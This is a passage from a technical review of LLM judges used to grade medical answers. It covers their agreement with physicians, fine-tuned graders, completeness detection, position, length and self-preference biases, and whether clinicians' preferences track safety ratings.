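*Artificial Authority*, another review, offers the plausible explanation that automated judges come close to clinicians when the task concerns observable properties. A fixed set of options isn't enough to produce close agreement. The lowest raw agreement in the table, 0.66, comes from a task in which GPT-5.2 decided whether a medical concept was a correct match, too broad, too narrow or unrelated, and choosing between "correct" and "too broad" still takes expertise.

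Graders are supposed to catch errors, but good results on clean material may not hold for faulty material. In another study in the same review, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, which fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

The choice of reference can affect measured agreement as much as the task does. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. When experts split on a yes/no question, either answer matches at least one of them, so the judge can't be marked wrong on that question if agreeing with any one expert is enough.

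### The same judges on five tasks

Studies are hard to compare because their judges, rubrics and physicians all differ. Buckley and colleagues tested the same judges on five tasks, using answers that 160 clinicians and nine AI models had given in earlier studies. Eleven physicians had given these answers a total of 9,217 scores. The judges received the published rubrics.

The table shows agreement, with weighted kappa in brackets. A judge's score counted as agreeing with the physicians' if the two differed by no more than one point on the two diagnosis tasks, which are scored from 0 to 5, or by no more than 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks.

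| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in published hard cases | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 67% (0.92) |
| Decisions about a patient's management | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes (NEJM Healer) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 77% (0.83) |
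| Diagnosis in real emergency patients | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 88% (0.66) |

No judge matched the physicians' agreement on all five tasks. Claude and Gemini each matched it on two, and GPT-5 on none. The five open models tested were generally further from the physicians.

Claude's lead on NEJM Healer, 82% against 77%, is weaker than it looks. With about 245 notes, each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, and Claude's kappa was slightly lower than the physicians'. The comparison also favored the judges, because their scores were compared with the physicians' reconciled or average score, while each physician was compared with one other physician. Leaving each physician out of the reference in turn, as Philipp and colleagues did, would have been fairer.

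The judges' scores also differed when they applied the same rubric to the same answers. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini gave an average of 74% of the available points, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. If a hospital required an average of 65%, the answers would pass with Gemini as the judge and fail with GPT-5 or Claude.

A fixed correction wouldn't solve this. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published hard cases, where it gave 71% and the physicians gave 88%, but the most lenient on emergency patients, where it gave 82% and the physicians gave 78%. Adding points to offset its harshness on the hard cases would have increased its error on the emergency patients.

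How much a consistently harsh judge matters depends on how its scores are used. Taking 15 points off every answer doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, because the same answer still comes first, but it does lower the scores reported in a published evaluation.

### Training a judge on physicians' scores

Buckley and colleagues addressed this problem by training a judge, PrecepTron, on a small number of physicians' scores. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained a separate set for each rubric, using 2 to 46 cases per task.

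| Task | Before training | PrecepTron | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hard cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Management decisions | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| NEJM Healer | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency patients | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

Training raised the grader's raw agreement with physicians on all five tasks, and it reached the physicians' level on three. The gain on diagnostic reasoning was measured on only 93 scored answers to two cases. Kappa fell on the emergency patients, so the claim that training helped on all five tasks holds only for raw agreement.

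Physicians gave mostly high scores, so a model can match many of their scores by rating every answer highly. To balance the training data, the group repeated answers with rarer scores up to five times. Without this step, raw agreement on NEJM Healer was almost the same (77% instead of 79%, averaged over three training runs), but kappa was 0.51 instead of 0.72.

Changing the prompt was less reliable. Adding five scored examples lowered the untrained model's agreement on NEJM Healer from 76% to 67%. A program that searches for better prompts lowered agreement on management decisions from 72% to 63%. These tests used only Qwen3-32B, so a stronger judge might make better use of examples.

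Combining judges didn't help much either. The average of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 agreed with physicians on 44% of the diagnostic reasoning answers, well below the rate for Gemini alone. Two of the three graded too harshly by a similar amount, and averaging can't remove an error that most of the judges share. In the German study, the best combination of five graders had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

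PrecepTron is small enough to run on a single 80 GB graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an outside company. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new scoring by physicians. But Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it learns the preferences of a particular panel, including any mistakes.

One of their examples suggests this happened. GPT-5 saw only the first few words about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and proposed three diagnoses: an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation, atrial fibrillation alone, and atrial flutter. The true diagnosis was a hole between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, caused by an earlier treatment for atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron gave the list the full 5 points, a score meant for lists that contain the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this borderline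 and suggest the physicians' leniency may explain it. It looks more like a plain error, since none of the three diagnoses would have led a doctor to look for the hole.

Agreement with physicians also can't show whether the rubric itself is good. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points in all four diagnostic reasoning cases tested after seeing at most 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each. In three of them, the correct diagnosis was not among its three candidates. For example, one patient had an infection of the heart lining, but GPT-5 suggested a type of arthritis, gonorrhoea that had spread through the body, and inflammation of the arteries. The rubric gives credit for well-argued candidates and sensible next steps, so a grader could apply it exactly as physicians do and still reward an answer that misses the disease. Some of the points may also be PrecepTron's mistakes, because it agreed with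 physicians on only 61% of answers to this task.

### Noticing what an answer leaves out

Completeness is especially hard to grade because the grader has to notice what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini could identify incomplete answers to patients. The study used a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist written for each question.

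The first dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed what each answer omitted and how much harm each omission could do. An answer counted as incomplete if any omission could do more than mild harm, and 34% of the answers were incomplete. The second has 1,281 conversations from HealthBench.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer worse than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. On MedExpert, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56 for every combination of judge and rubric. On HealthBench, the highest AUC was 0.66, excluding the checklists, which had also been used to produce the labels.

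Scores this low make the judges useless for deciding which answers a clinician should review. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

F1 would have made the judges look much better. On the three-point scale, adding instructions and examples to the prompt raised Llama's F1 on HealthBench from 0.07 to 0.61, largely because Llama flagged many more answers. By the study's definition, 77% of the HealthBench answers were incomplete, so a judge that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.87, higher than any judge achieved without the checklists.

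DeLucia and colleagues then compared reasons. When a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons identified the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant woman had asked about lifting weights. The clinician's reason was that the answer lacked a warning about weights falling on her abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked advice about when to stop exercising and about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

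If a developer used the judge's criticism to rewrite the answer, the clinician's warning would still be missing. But the judge's points seem at least as important as the clinician's, so the judge's reasons can differ from the clinician's without being worse. Showing the judge's list to a second clinician would help separate useful additions from padding.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the "clinician" labels on HealthBench came from GPT-4.1, which had checked sample answers against the physicians' criteria. DeLucia and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 partly because they report its F1 against physicians as 0.79, which is probably an error for 0.709. Second, GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges being tested, also decided whether two reasons matched, guided by a few examples that the researchers had labelled. The AUC on MedExpert is the most convincing result because it depends on neither GPT-4.1's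 labels nor GPT-5 Mini's matching, although none of the judges was among the strongest models of 2026.

In the excluded checklist results, the three judges reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 against GPT-4.1's labels when given the physicians' criteria. This shows that different models give similar verdicts when told what to look for, but it doesn't show that they agree with clinicians. On MedExpert, where a model had to write the checklist, the AUC fell to about 0.50. A completeness grader therefore seems to depend heavily on a physician having named the missing item in advance.

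### Whether a grader is too strict or too lenient

Two graders that agree with physicians equally often can make opposite mistakes, with one flagging sound answers and the other approving dangerous ones. Developers therefore need to count the two kinds of error separately.

Geng and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1, which labelled their training data and agreed with physicians on 93.2% of verdicts. They found that 64% of its errors were false positives and 34% were false negatives, which leaves 2% unexplained. The largest sources were these:

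| Type of error | Source | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Permissive criteria for information about medical risk | 23% |
| False positive | Unclear standard for whether the opening sentence answers the question | 19% |
| False negative | Misreading of specialised medical definitions | 17% |
| False negative | Inconsistent treatment of disclaimers | 10% |

Their interpretation contradicts their definitions. They define a false positive as a sound answer that GPT-4.1 flagged as a violation, and a false negative as a violation that it missed. By these definitions, a grader with mostly false positives is too strict. Yet they conclude that GPT-4.1 tends toward "leniency in safety-sensitive contexts" and blame permissive criteria, which should lead a grader to miss violations.

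The paper may have swapped the definitions. If "positive" meant that GPT-4.1 had accepted an answer, a false positive would be an accepted violation, and both the leniency and the permissive criteria would make sense. But the paper also describes the false negatives as violations that GPT-4.1 failed to detect, which fits the definitions as printed. It doesn't settle which reading is correct. A developer would relax the grader's instructions if it raised too many false alarms, but tighten them if it missed violations.

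The shares of false positives and false negatives among a grader's errors are also hard to interpret without the number of sound and faulty answers. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives 1,000 verdicts, 950 on sound answers and 50 on violations. At 93.2% agreement it makes 68 errors, about 44 of them false positives and 23 false negatives. It wrongly flags fewer than 5% of the sound answers but misses 46% of the violations. The grader would then be dangerously lenient, even though most of its errors were false positives.

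Precision and recall avoid this confusion. Geng and colleagues report both for how well the graders they tested on ProMedical-Bench detected safety violations. GPT-5 found 73.9% of the violations, and 79.2% of its alarms were correct. Gemini 3 Pro found only 60.3%, and the group's own reward model found 86.8%. A developer can see from these figures that GPT-5 would miss about a quarter of the violations as this benchmark defines them.

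### Changing the grader changes the benchmark

A benchmark score depends on the grader as well as the model under test. OpenAI grades HealthBench with GPT-4.1, and Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini by default. The table compares OpenAI's published scores with those from Inspect Evals. The Consensus figures are 100% minus the error rate.

| Test | Model | OpenAI's score | Inspect's score |
|---|---|---|---|
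| HealthBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 22% |
| HealthBench | GPT-4o | 32% | 32% |
| HealthBench | o3 | 60% | 51% |
| HealthBench Hard | o1 | 8% | 18% |
| HealthBench Hard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 21% |
| HealthBench Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 24% |
| HealthBench Consensus | o1 | 92% | 80% |
| HealthBench Consensus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 78% |
| HealthBench Consensus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 81% |

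Besides using a different grader, Inspect generated new answers, used a later version of Gemini, and ran only 250 conversations for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. With 250 conversations, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 points or more.

GPT-4o mini doesn't look simply lenient or strict here. Low scores rose and high scores fell, which is what random errors would produce. If a grader reverses a share e of its verdicts at random, a true rate p becomes

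p + e × (1 − 2p)

With e = 15%, a rate of 92% falls to about 79% and a rate of 8% rises to about 21%. These shifts are close to several of the changes in the table, but the match is only rough because most HealthBench scores are weighted totals and GPT-4.1 makes errors of its own. Random errors of this size would also shrink every difference between models by 30%, which would make it harder to see which model is better.

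Inspect's developers compared three small graders with the physicians' verdicts, found no statistically significant difference among them, and kept GPT-4o mini even though they considered it outdated. That is a reasonable way to choose among the three, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o mini's scores are interchangeable with GPT-4.1's. Even two graders with identical macro F1 could give a model different scores if one raised more false alarms and the other missed more failures.

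A grader can also change without the developer's knowledge when a company updates a model but keeps its name. None of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed tested whether a grader's verdicts stayed stable over time. Developers can guard against such changes by recording the exact version and keeping the sample that physicians labelled. Running a new grader on that sample takes little work, because the physicians' verdicts on the old answers still stand. Physicians need to label new answers when the answers being graded change, for instance because a newer model makes mistakes that the old sample doesn't contain.

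## Testing a grader for bias towards length, position and its own answers

A grader can agree with physicians fairly often and still base some verdicts on features with no medical meaning, such as which answer came first, which was longer or which the grader wrote. An overall agreement figure doesn't separate these verdicts from sound ones. Developers can expose them by changing one such feature while keeping the medical content the same, then checking whether the verdict changes.

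### Position

An LLM judge that compares two answers reads them one after the other in a single prompt, so the order can affect its verdict. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't have this bias.

The standard check is a swap test, in which the judge sees every pair twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in this way:

| Result | Pairs |
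|---|---|
| Picks the same answer in both orders | 150 |
| Picks whichever answer comes first | 35 |
| Picks whichever answer comes second | 15 |

The judge reverses its verdict on 50 of the 200 pairs, or 25%, when the answers are swapped. Yet it picks the first answer in only 220 of its 400 verdicts, or 55%, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Counting reversals therefore detects more of the judge's sensitivity to position than counting how often the first answer wins.

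*CLR-voyance* used the weaker check, placing the two answers in random order and recording how often each judge picked the first.

| Judge | First answer picked, spine | First answer picked, obesity |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 57.9% of 76 | 54.9% of 133 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.6% of 74 | 55.6% of 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% of 72 | 57.4% of 129 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.5% of 74 | 67.4% of 132 |
| GPT-5 | 54.1% of 74 | 53.9% of 128 |

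An unbiased judge would pick the first answer in about half of n verdicts, with a standard deviation of √n / 2. For the 76 spine verdicts, that means 38 first answers with a standard deviation of 4.4. MedGemma-27B picked 44, and an unbiased judge would land at least that far from 38 about one time in five. On obesity, it picked the first answer in 73 of 133 verdicts, which is even weaker evidence of bias. Across both sets, it picked the first answer 56% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 63%, so the results don't establish a bias but don't rule out a substantial one.

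GPT-4.1-mini has a clear bias towards the first answer, which it picked in 89 of 132 obesity verdicts, four standard deviations above the 66 expected without bias. If position decides a share f of the verdicts, always in favour of the first answer, and content decides the rest, the first answer wins 0.5 + f/2 of the time. A rate of 67.4% then implies that position decided about 35% of the verdicts. The researchers call only the obesity result an outlier, but the judge's first-answer rate on spine was also well above 50%.

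Random placement may also put the better answer first more often than second by chance. A swap test avoids this by grading each pair twice, once in each order.

The easiest remedy is to instruct the judge. Ding and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Developers still need a swap test to find out whether the instruction works.

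*ConRub-Med* applies a stricter remedy when all eight answers to a training question earn the same reward, because the policy model would otherwise learn nothing from that question. A program splits the answers into four random pairs, and Qwen3-32B judges each pair in both orders. If the same answer wins both times, it gets +1 and the other gets −1. If Qwen3-32B picks a different answer the second time, or calls either comparison a tie, both answers get 0.

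If each pair is judged in both orders and inconsistent verdicts are discarded, a judge that always picked the first answer would have no influence on training. This requires eight comparisons instead of four. Losing the inconsistent pairs seems acceptable, because a preference that depends on the order is poor guidance for training. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses a milder rule that keeps the winner of one comparison if the other is a tie. This preserves more pairs but accepts weaker evidence.

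Neither rule guarantees a sound verdict. A judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the same answer twice in half of all pairs. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would also pick the same one twice, because swapping the answers doesn't change their length.

### Length

If longer answers usually win in the training data, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. The length set in Medical RewardBench uses pairs of equal length to remove this shortcut. The five reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 17 to 26 points lower on it than on the easy set. That drop doesn't measure length bias, because the easy set also had larger differences in quality and GPT-4 always wrote one of the answers.

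A better test would sort pairs of similar difficulty by whether the better answer is longer, equally long or shorter. Suppose a grader picks the better answer in 90% of pairs where it is longer and 65% of pairs where it is shorter. The 25-point gap would suggest that length influences many of the grader's verdicts.

Developers can also count how often a grader picks the longer answer, but the result is hard to interpret in medicine. An unbiased grader would pick the first answer 50% of the time, because order has nothing to do with quality, but it might pick the longer answer much more often than that. For example, adding the daily limit to a reply to a parent about paracetamol makes the reply both longer and safer. *CLR-voyance* nevertheless treats 50% as the unbiased rate for length.

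Physicians' choices on the same pairs are a better standard, although physicians may also prefer long answers. The family doctors in *CLR-voyance* chose the longer answer in 98% of decisive verdicts on pairs with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B but in only 37% on pairs with GPT-5. By that standard, a grader that picked the longer answer 70% of the time in both comparisons would pick it too rarely in the first and too often in the second.

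LLM judges don't always favour longer answers. On the spine pairs where the surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B's longer answer, all five judges usually picked GPT-5's shorter one.

A developer can edit an answer to test the effects of length and content separately. The first test adds sentences that repeat earlier advice, after a physician has confirmed that they add nothing. The score should not rise. The second test removes one important warning, which should lower the score even though the length barely changes. A grader that fails both tests is responding to the amount of text and missing its medical content.

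In medicine, testing only on pairs of equal length excludes many cases in which the better answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning. A length penalty during training, such as the one *ConRub-Med* applies to overlong answers, penalizes necessary warnings as well as padding. Starting the penalty only at lengths that good answers rarely reach would reduce this problem.

### Preference for its own answers

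An LLM judge may favour answers that it or a related model wrote. One explanation is that the judge recognises its own style. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was more closely related to how well a judge could identify its own answers than to how predictable the text was to it. Scores can also be inflated without favouritism when the model that writes an answer and the model that judges it share gaps in knowledge. For example, a model may write that an unsafe drug is safe in pregnancy and then mark that claim as correct.

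A judge that gives its own answers high marks isn't necessarily biased, since the answers may be good or the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that an answer fails, and count how often the judge wrongly marks them as met:

ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers / average error rate on unrelated models' answers

If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

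They tested twelve models, each as both writer and judge. They began with tasks that a program can check, so the correct verdicts were known. On coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. When answers were grouped by difficulty, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the groups with enough data, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Clear criteria are therefore not enough to prevent the bias.

They then applied the same method to HealthBench. The last column of the table shows how many points each judge adds to its own overall score, after subtracting its average leniency or strictness towards all twelve models.

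| Judge | Ratio on HealthBench | Change in its own score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | −0.2 |

A shift of 4.6 points is large enough to matter, because GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by only 2.5 points on HealthBench Professional.

The bias isn't universal. Six of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, four had ratios clearly below 1, and two had ratios compatible with 1. These counts may overstate the certainty, because the intervals treat verdicts on the same answer as independent.

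The medical results also lack physicians' verdicts on these answers. Pombal and colleagues instead treated the majority vote of five judges as the truth. Four of the judges in the table, all except GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B, helped decide what counted as an error in their own grading, which makes their self-preference look smaller. GPT-5 had no vote, so its higher ratio isn't strictly comparable with theirs. It may also have been right in some cases where the majority was wrong.

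Self-preference was also stronger on criteria that subtract points than on those that add them, and stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. This is a concern for medical grading because a missed penalty or a missing referral can be far more serious than a lost point for detail.

Philipp and colleagues tested self-preference in German using five judge models that had also written the short answers being graded. They compared each judge's verdict on its own answer with the average verdict on the same answer from judges in other model families. Four of the five marked their own answers correct more often than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B marked its own answers correct less often, by 4.4 points. Verdicts on a related model's answers were also more favourable in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

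Both sides judge the same answer, so these gaps can't come from differences in quality, but they can come from a judge being lenient towards all answers. Suppose a judge marks its own answers correct 12 percentage points more often than the outside judges do, and unrelated models' answers 9 points more often. Its self-preference is then only 3 points, but this method would give 12. Physicians labelled nearly all the answers in the study, so the ratio that Pombal and colleagues use could be calculated with those labels as the ground truth.

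DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, allowed for leniency by comparing each judge with an unrelated one. They tested two small models, one Qwen and one Granite, as coaches for dental hygiene students. In 14 comparisons, neither the Qwen judge nor the Granite judge favoured the coach from its own family by more than chance could explain. With about 200 answers per model, however, the Qwen judge could still have favoured the Qwen coach by up to 4.5 points out of 100 on safety. Both coaches had also learned from feedback written by Claude, which may have hidden their families' usual style.

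*CLR-voyance* reports that GPT-5 consistently chose its own answer over CLR-voyance-8B's in 22 spine pairs, and attributes this to self-preference. But Qwen3-32B, which is unrelated to GPT-5, also picked GPT-5's answer in 20 of the 22, even though CLR-voyance-8B is built on a Qwen model. Most of GPT-5's choices may therefore reflect qualities that lead other judges to the same choice.

Using a judge from a different model family can reduce self-preference, but a weak judge can distort scores more than a biased one from the same family. On HealthBench, seven of the other judges underrated GPT-5 by 3 to 13 points relative to the majority, in several cases by more than GPT-5 overrated itself. Having judges check criteria one answer at a time also helps. On the instruction-following test, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers directly.

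### Repeatable verdicts and judges that never abstain

Another common check is to run a grader several times on the same answers. If its scores vary widely, they are too noisy to trust, but stable scores can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score general, non-medical answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score every time for 97.3% of answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34.

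The dental coaching study shows how this can happen in a health setting. DeShong and colleagues ran three local judges at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next word, so repeated runs should give nearly identical output. When they reran the items for which a judge had returned no usable score, the same scores were missing again.

The three judges gave the same 200 answers average correctness scores of 0.86, 0.93 and 0.95. Repeating the runs would probably reproduce all three averages, but at most one can match the average experts would give. No dental hygiene expert has graded the answers, so nobody knows which judge is closest.

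Some faults are obvious without an expert. The Qwen coach produced 35 answers that ran to the length limit, and nearly all of them contained repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. Four of the five judges scored these answers 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance, on average, than normal answers. Granite-4.2-30B gave them an average of 0.98, compared with 0.99 for normal answers. Including a few deliberately spoiled answers would have exposed this problem, but a repeat test would not.

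Always giving a verdict can similarly hide a grader's uncertainty. In the German study, physicians declined to give a verdict more often on harder questions, but seven of the nine LLM judges declined at most 0.51% of the time overall. Of those seven, only GPT-5 Nano declined noticeably more often as questions got harder, from 0.08% on the easiest to 1.38% on the hardest. The two weakest judges, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, declined most often (6.4% and 4.2%), but Qwen3-4B declined less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

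The prompt may explain part of this, because it described each judge as a medical expert and allowed it to abstain only if it lacked the necessary expertise. Asking for the probability that an answer is correct might reveal more uncertainty. Developers can also use inconsistency as a warning sign, for instance by sending a pair to a physician when swapping the order of the answers reverses the verdict.

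### Panels of different graders

A panel of judges from different model families can reduce self-preference because only one or two of them will be scoring an answer from their own family. If one of five judges scores its own answers 4.6 points too high and the others are unbiased, the panel's average is about 0.9 points too high. When the panel votes on a single criterion, the biased judge changes the result only if the other four are evenly split.

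Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of judges from five model families on the instruction-following task. The panel's majority vote was at least as accurate as each judge alone and showed less self-preference, but some bias remained. The judges' strength contributed more to the improvement than their variety did. Removing the criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced the bias, but in a medical benchmark this might remove the most difficult criteria.

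The evidence that panels agree with physicians better than single judges do is weak. The best combination in the German study barely beat Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though Philipp and colleagues gave the panel an advantage by choosing it on the same 200 questions they used to test it. A majority vote also won't remove a bias towards longer answers if all five judges share it.

Panels also multiply the cost. *ConRub-Med* scores 256 answers in each training step, so a panel of five judges would need 1,280 gradings per step. The extra cost may be affordable for a published evaluation, which runs once, but it is harder to justify over thousands of training steps. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to use one strong judge from an unrelated model family and spend the savings on physicians' labels.

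Majority voting is also risky for rare dangers. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 121 of 400 answers and was the only judge to flag 39 of them. Those 39 flags may be false alarms, or they may mark inventions that the other four judges missed. A majority vote would discard them all without settling the question. In total, there were 67 answers that only one of the five judges flagged, few enough for an expert to read them all.

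## Checking whether preferred answers are also safer

Removing a grader's biases brings its judgments closer to physicians' preferences, but that helps patients only if physicians tend to prefer the safer answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' preferences with the same clinicians' safety ratings and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their figures show a closer link between the two than the title suggests, but preference alone doesn't measure how often a model's answers are dangerous.

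### Preferences and safety ratings in MOOVE

The data come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians read two model answers to the same question, in random order and without the models' names, and choose the better one. They also score answers on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (factual correctness and agreement with current guidelines).

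Scores run from −2, for a dangerous or materially misleading answer, to +2, for a strong one. An answer gets −1 if it could mislead or omits a key constraint. Elhassan and colleagues count any score of −1 or below as a clinically meaningful failure, so their failure rates include both dangerous advice and milder faults.

The study covers 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. Thirteen models answered 9,236 questions from 76 specialties. An earlier version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, reached the same conclusion from 18,685 comparisons.

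Developers also train models on such data. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 evaluations by 241 clinicians to align and assess a medical model with 70 billion parameters. A gap between preference and safety could therefore affect a model's behaviour as well as its place on a leaderboard.

### Ranking models by preference and by failures

The table lists the models from most to least preferred. The preference score is a Bradley–Terry strength, and the other columns show the share of ratings at −1 or below. Only five models have results for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

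| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | ECG failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | 34.8% |
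| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | – |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | 53.3% |

Clinicians liked gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally. The difference of 0.09 in preference score means that they would choose gpt-oss-120b over Gemini 2.5 Flash about 52% of the time. But gpt-oss-120b failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preference scores alone would not predict this gap, though some of it may exist because the models did not all answer the same questions.

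Elhassan and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures. They number the most preferred model 1, so a negative correlation would mean that the models clinicians liked more also failed more. The twelve models in their table don't support this. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's rank by preference and its rank by failures, with the fewest failures ranked first. For example, gpt-oss-120b ranks first by preference and twelfth by failures, so its d² is 121. The d² values for all twelve models add up to 267.5, which gives a correlation of 1 − 1,605 / 1,716, or 0.06, which is practically none.

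The published correlation of −0.64 is probably an error. The table omits the thirteenth model, but even the most extreme result for that model would only move the correlation to −0.16 or 0.27. Using preference scores instead of ranks would still give a correlation near zero, and a true −0.64 would then mean that preferred models failed less, the opposite of the paper's argument.

Preference and safety may still be related despite the near-zero correlation, because with only twelve models its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. The mix of questions also distorts the failure rates. The five models with ECG results failed on accuracy in 26% to 42% of ratings, while none of the other seven failed in more than 18.4%. Llama 3.3 70B's perfect accuracy record seems to come from three ratings, because scores of 2, 2 and 1 would reproduce its published average and interval exactly.

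### When one clinician judges both answers

Comparing two answers to the same question avoids most of these problems. The data include the clinician's safety ratings for both answers in 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. The table shows how the chosen answer's rating compared with the rejected one's.

| Criterion | Chosen answer better | Tie | Chosen answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
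| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no more harmless than the rejected one in 46.0% of comparisons. The two answers tied in 42.0% of comparisons, and the rejected answer was more harmless in 4.0%. When clinicians rated one answer as more harmless, they chose it 93% of the time (54.0 / 58.0), and when they rated one as more accurate, they chose it 97% of the time. These strong associations are hard to reconcile with the claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

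A tie may also be harmless. If both answers to a question about hay fever score +2, the clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one. But if both recommend a dangerous dose and score −2, the clinician still has to choose one, and a reward model trained on that choice will learn to score one dangerous answer above another. The published results don't separate these two kinds of tie, but in 19.8% of comparisons the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria.

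The association may be weaker than it looks, because the same clinician gave both the preference and the ratings. A clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. A better test would have a second group of clinicians rate safety without knowing which answer was preferred.

*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin et al., 2026), from the same laboratory, also used MOOVE ratings. Clinicians scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one by an average of 0.76 points for harmlessness and 1.05 for relevance and completeness. An LLM judge's scores for the two answers differed by only 0.03 points for harmlessness and 0.32 for completeness.

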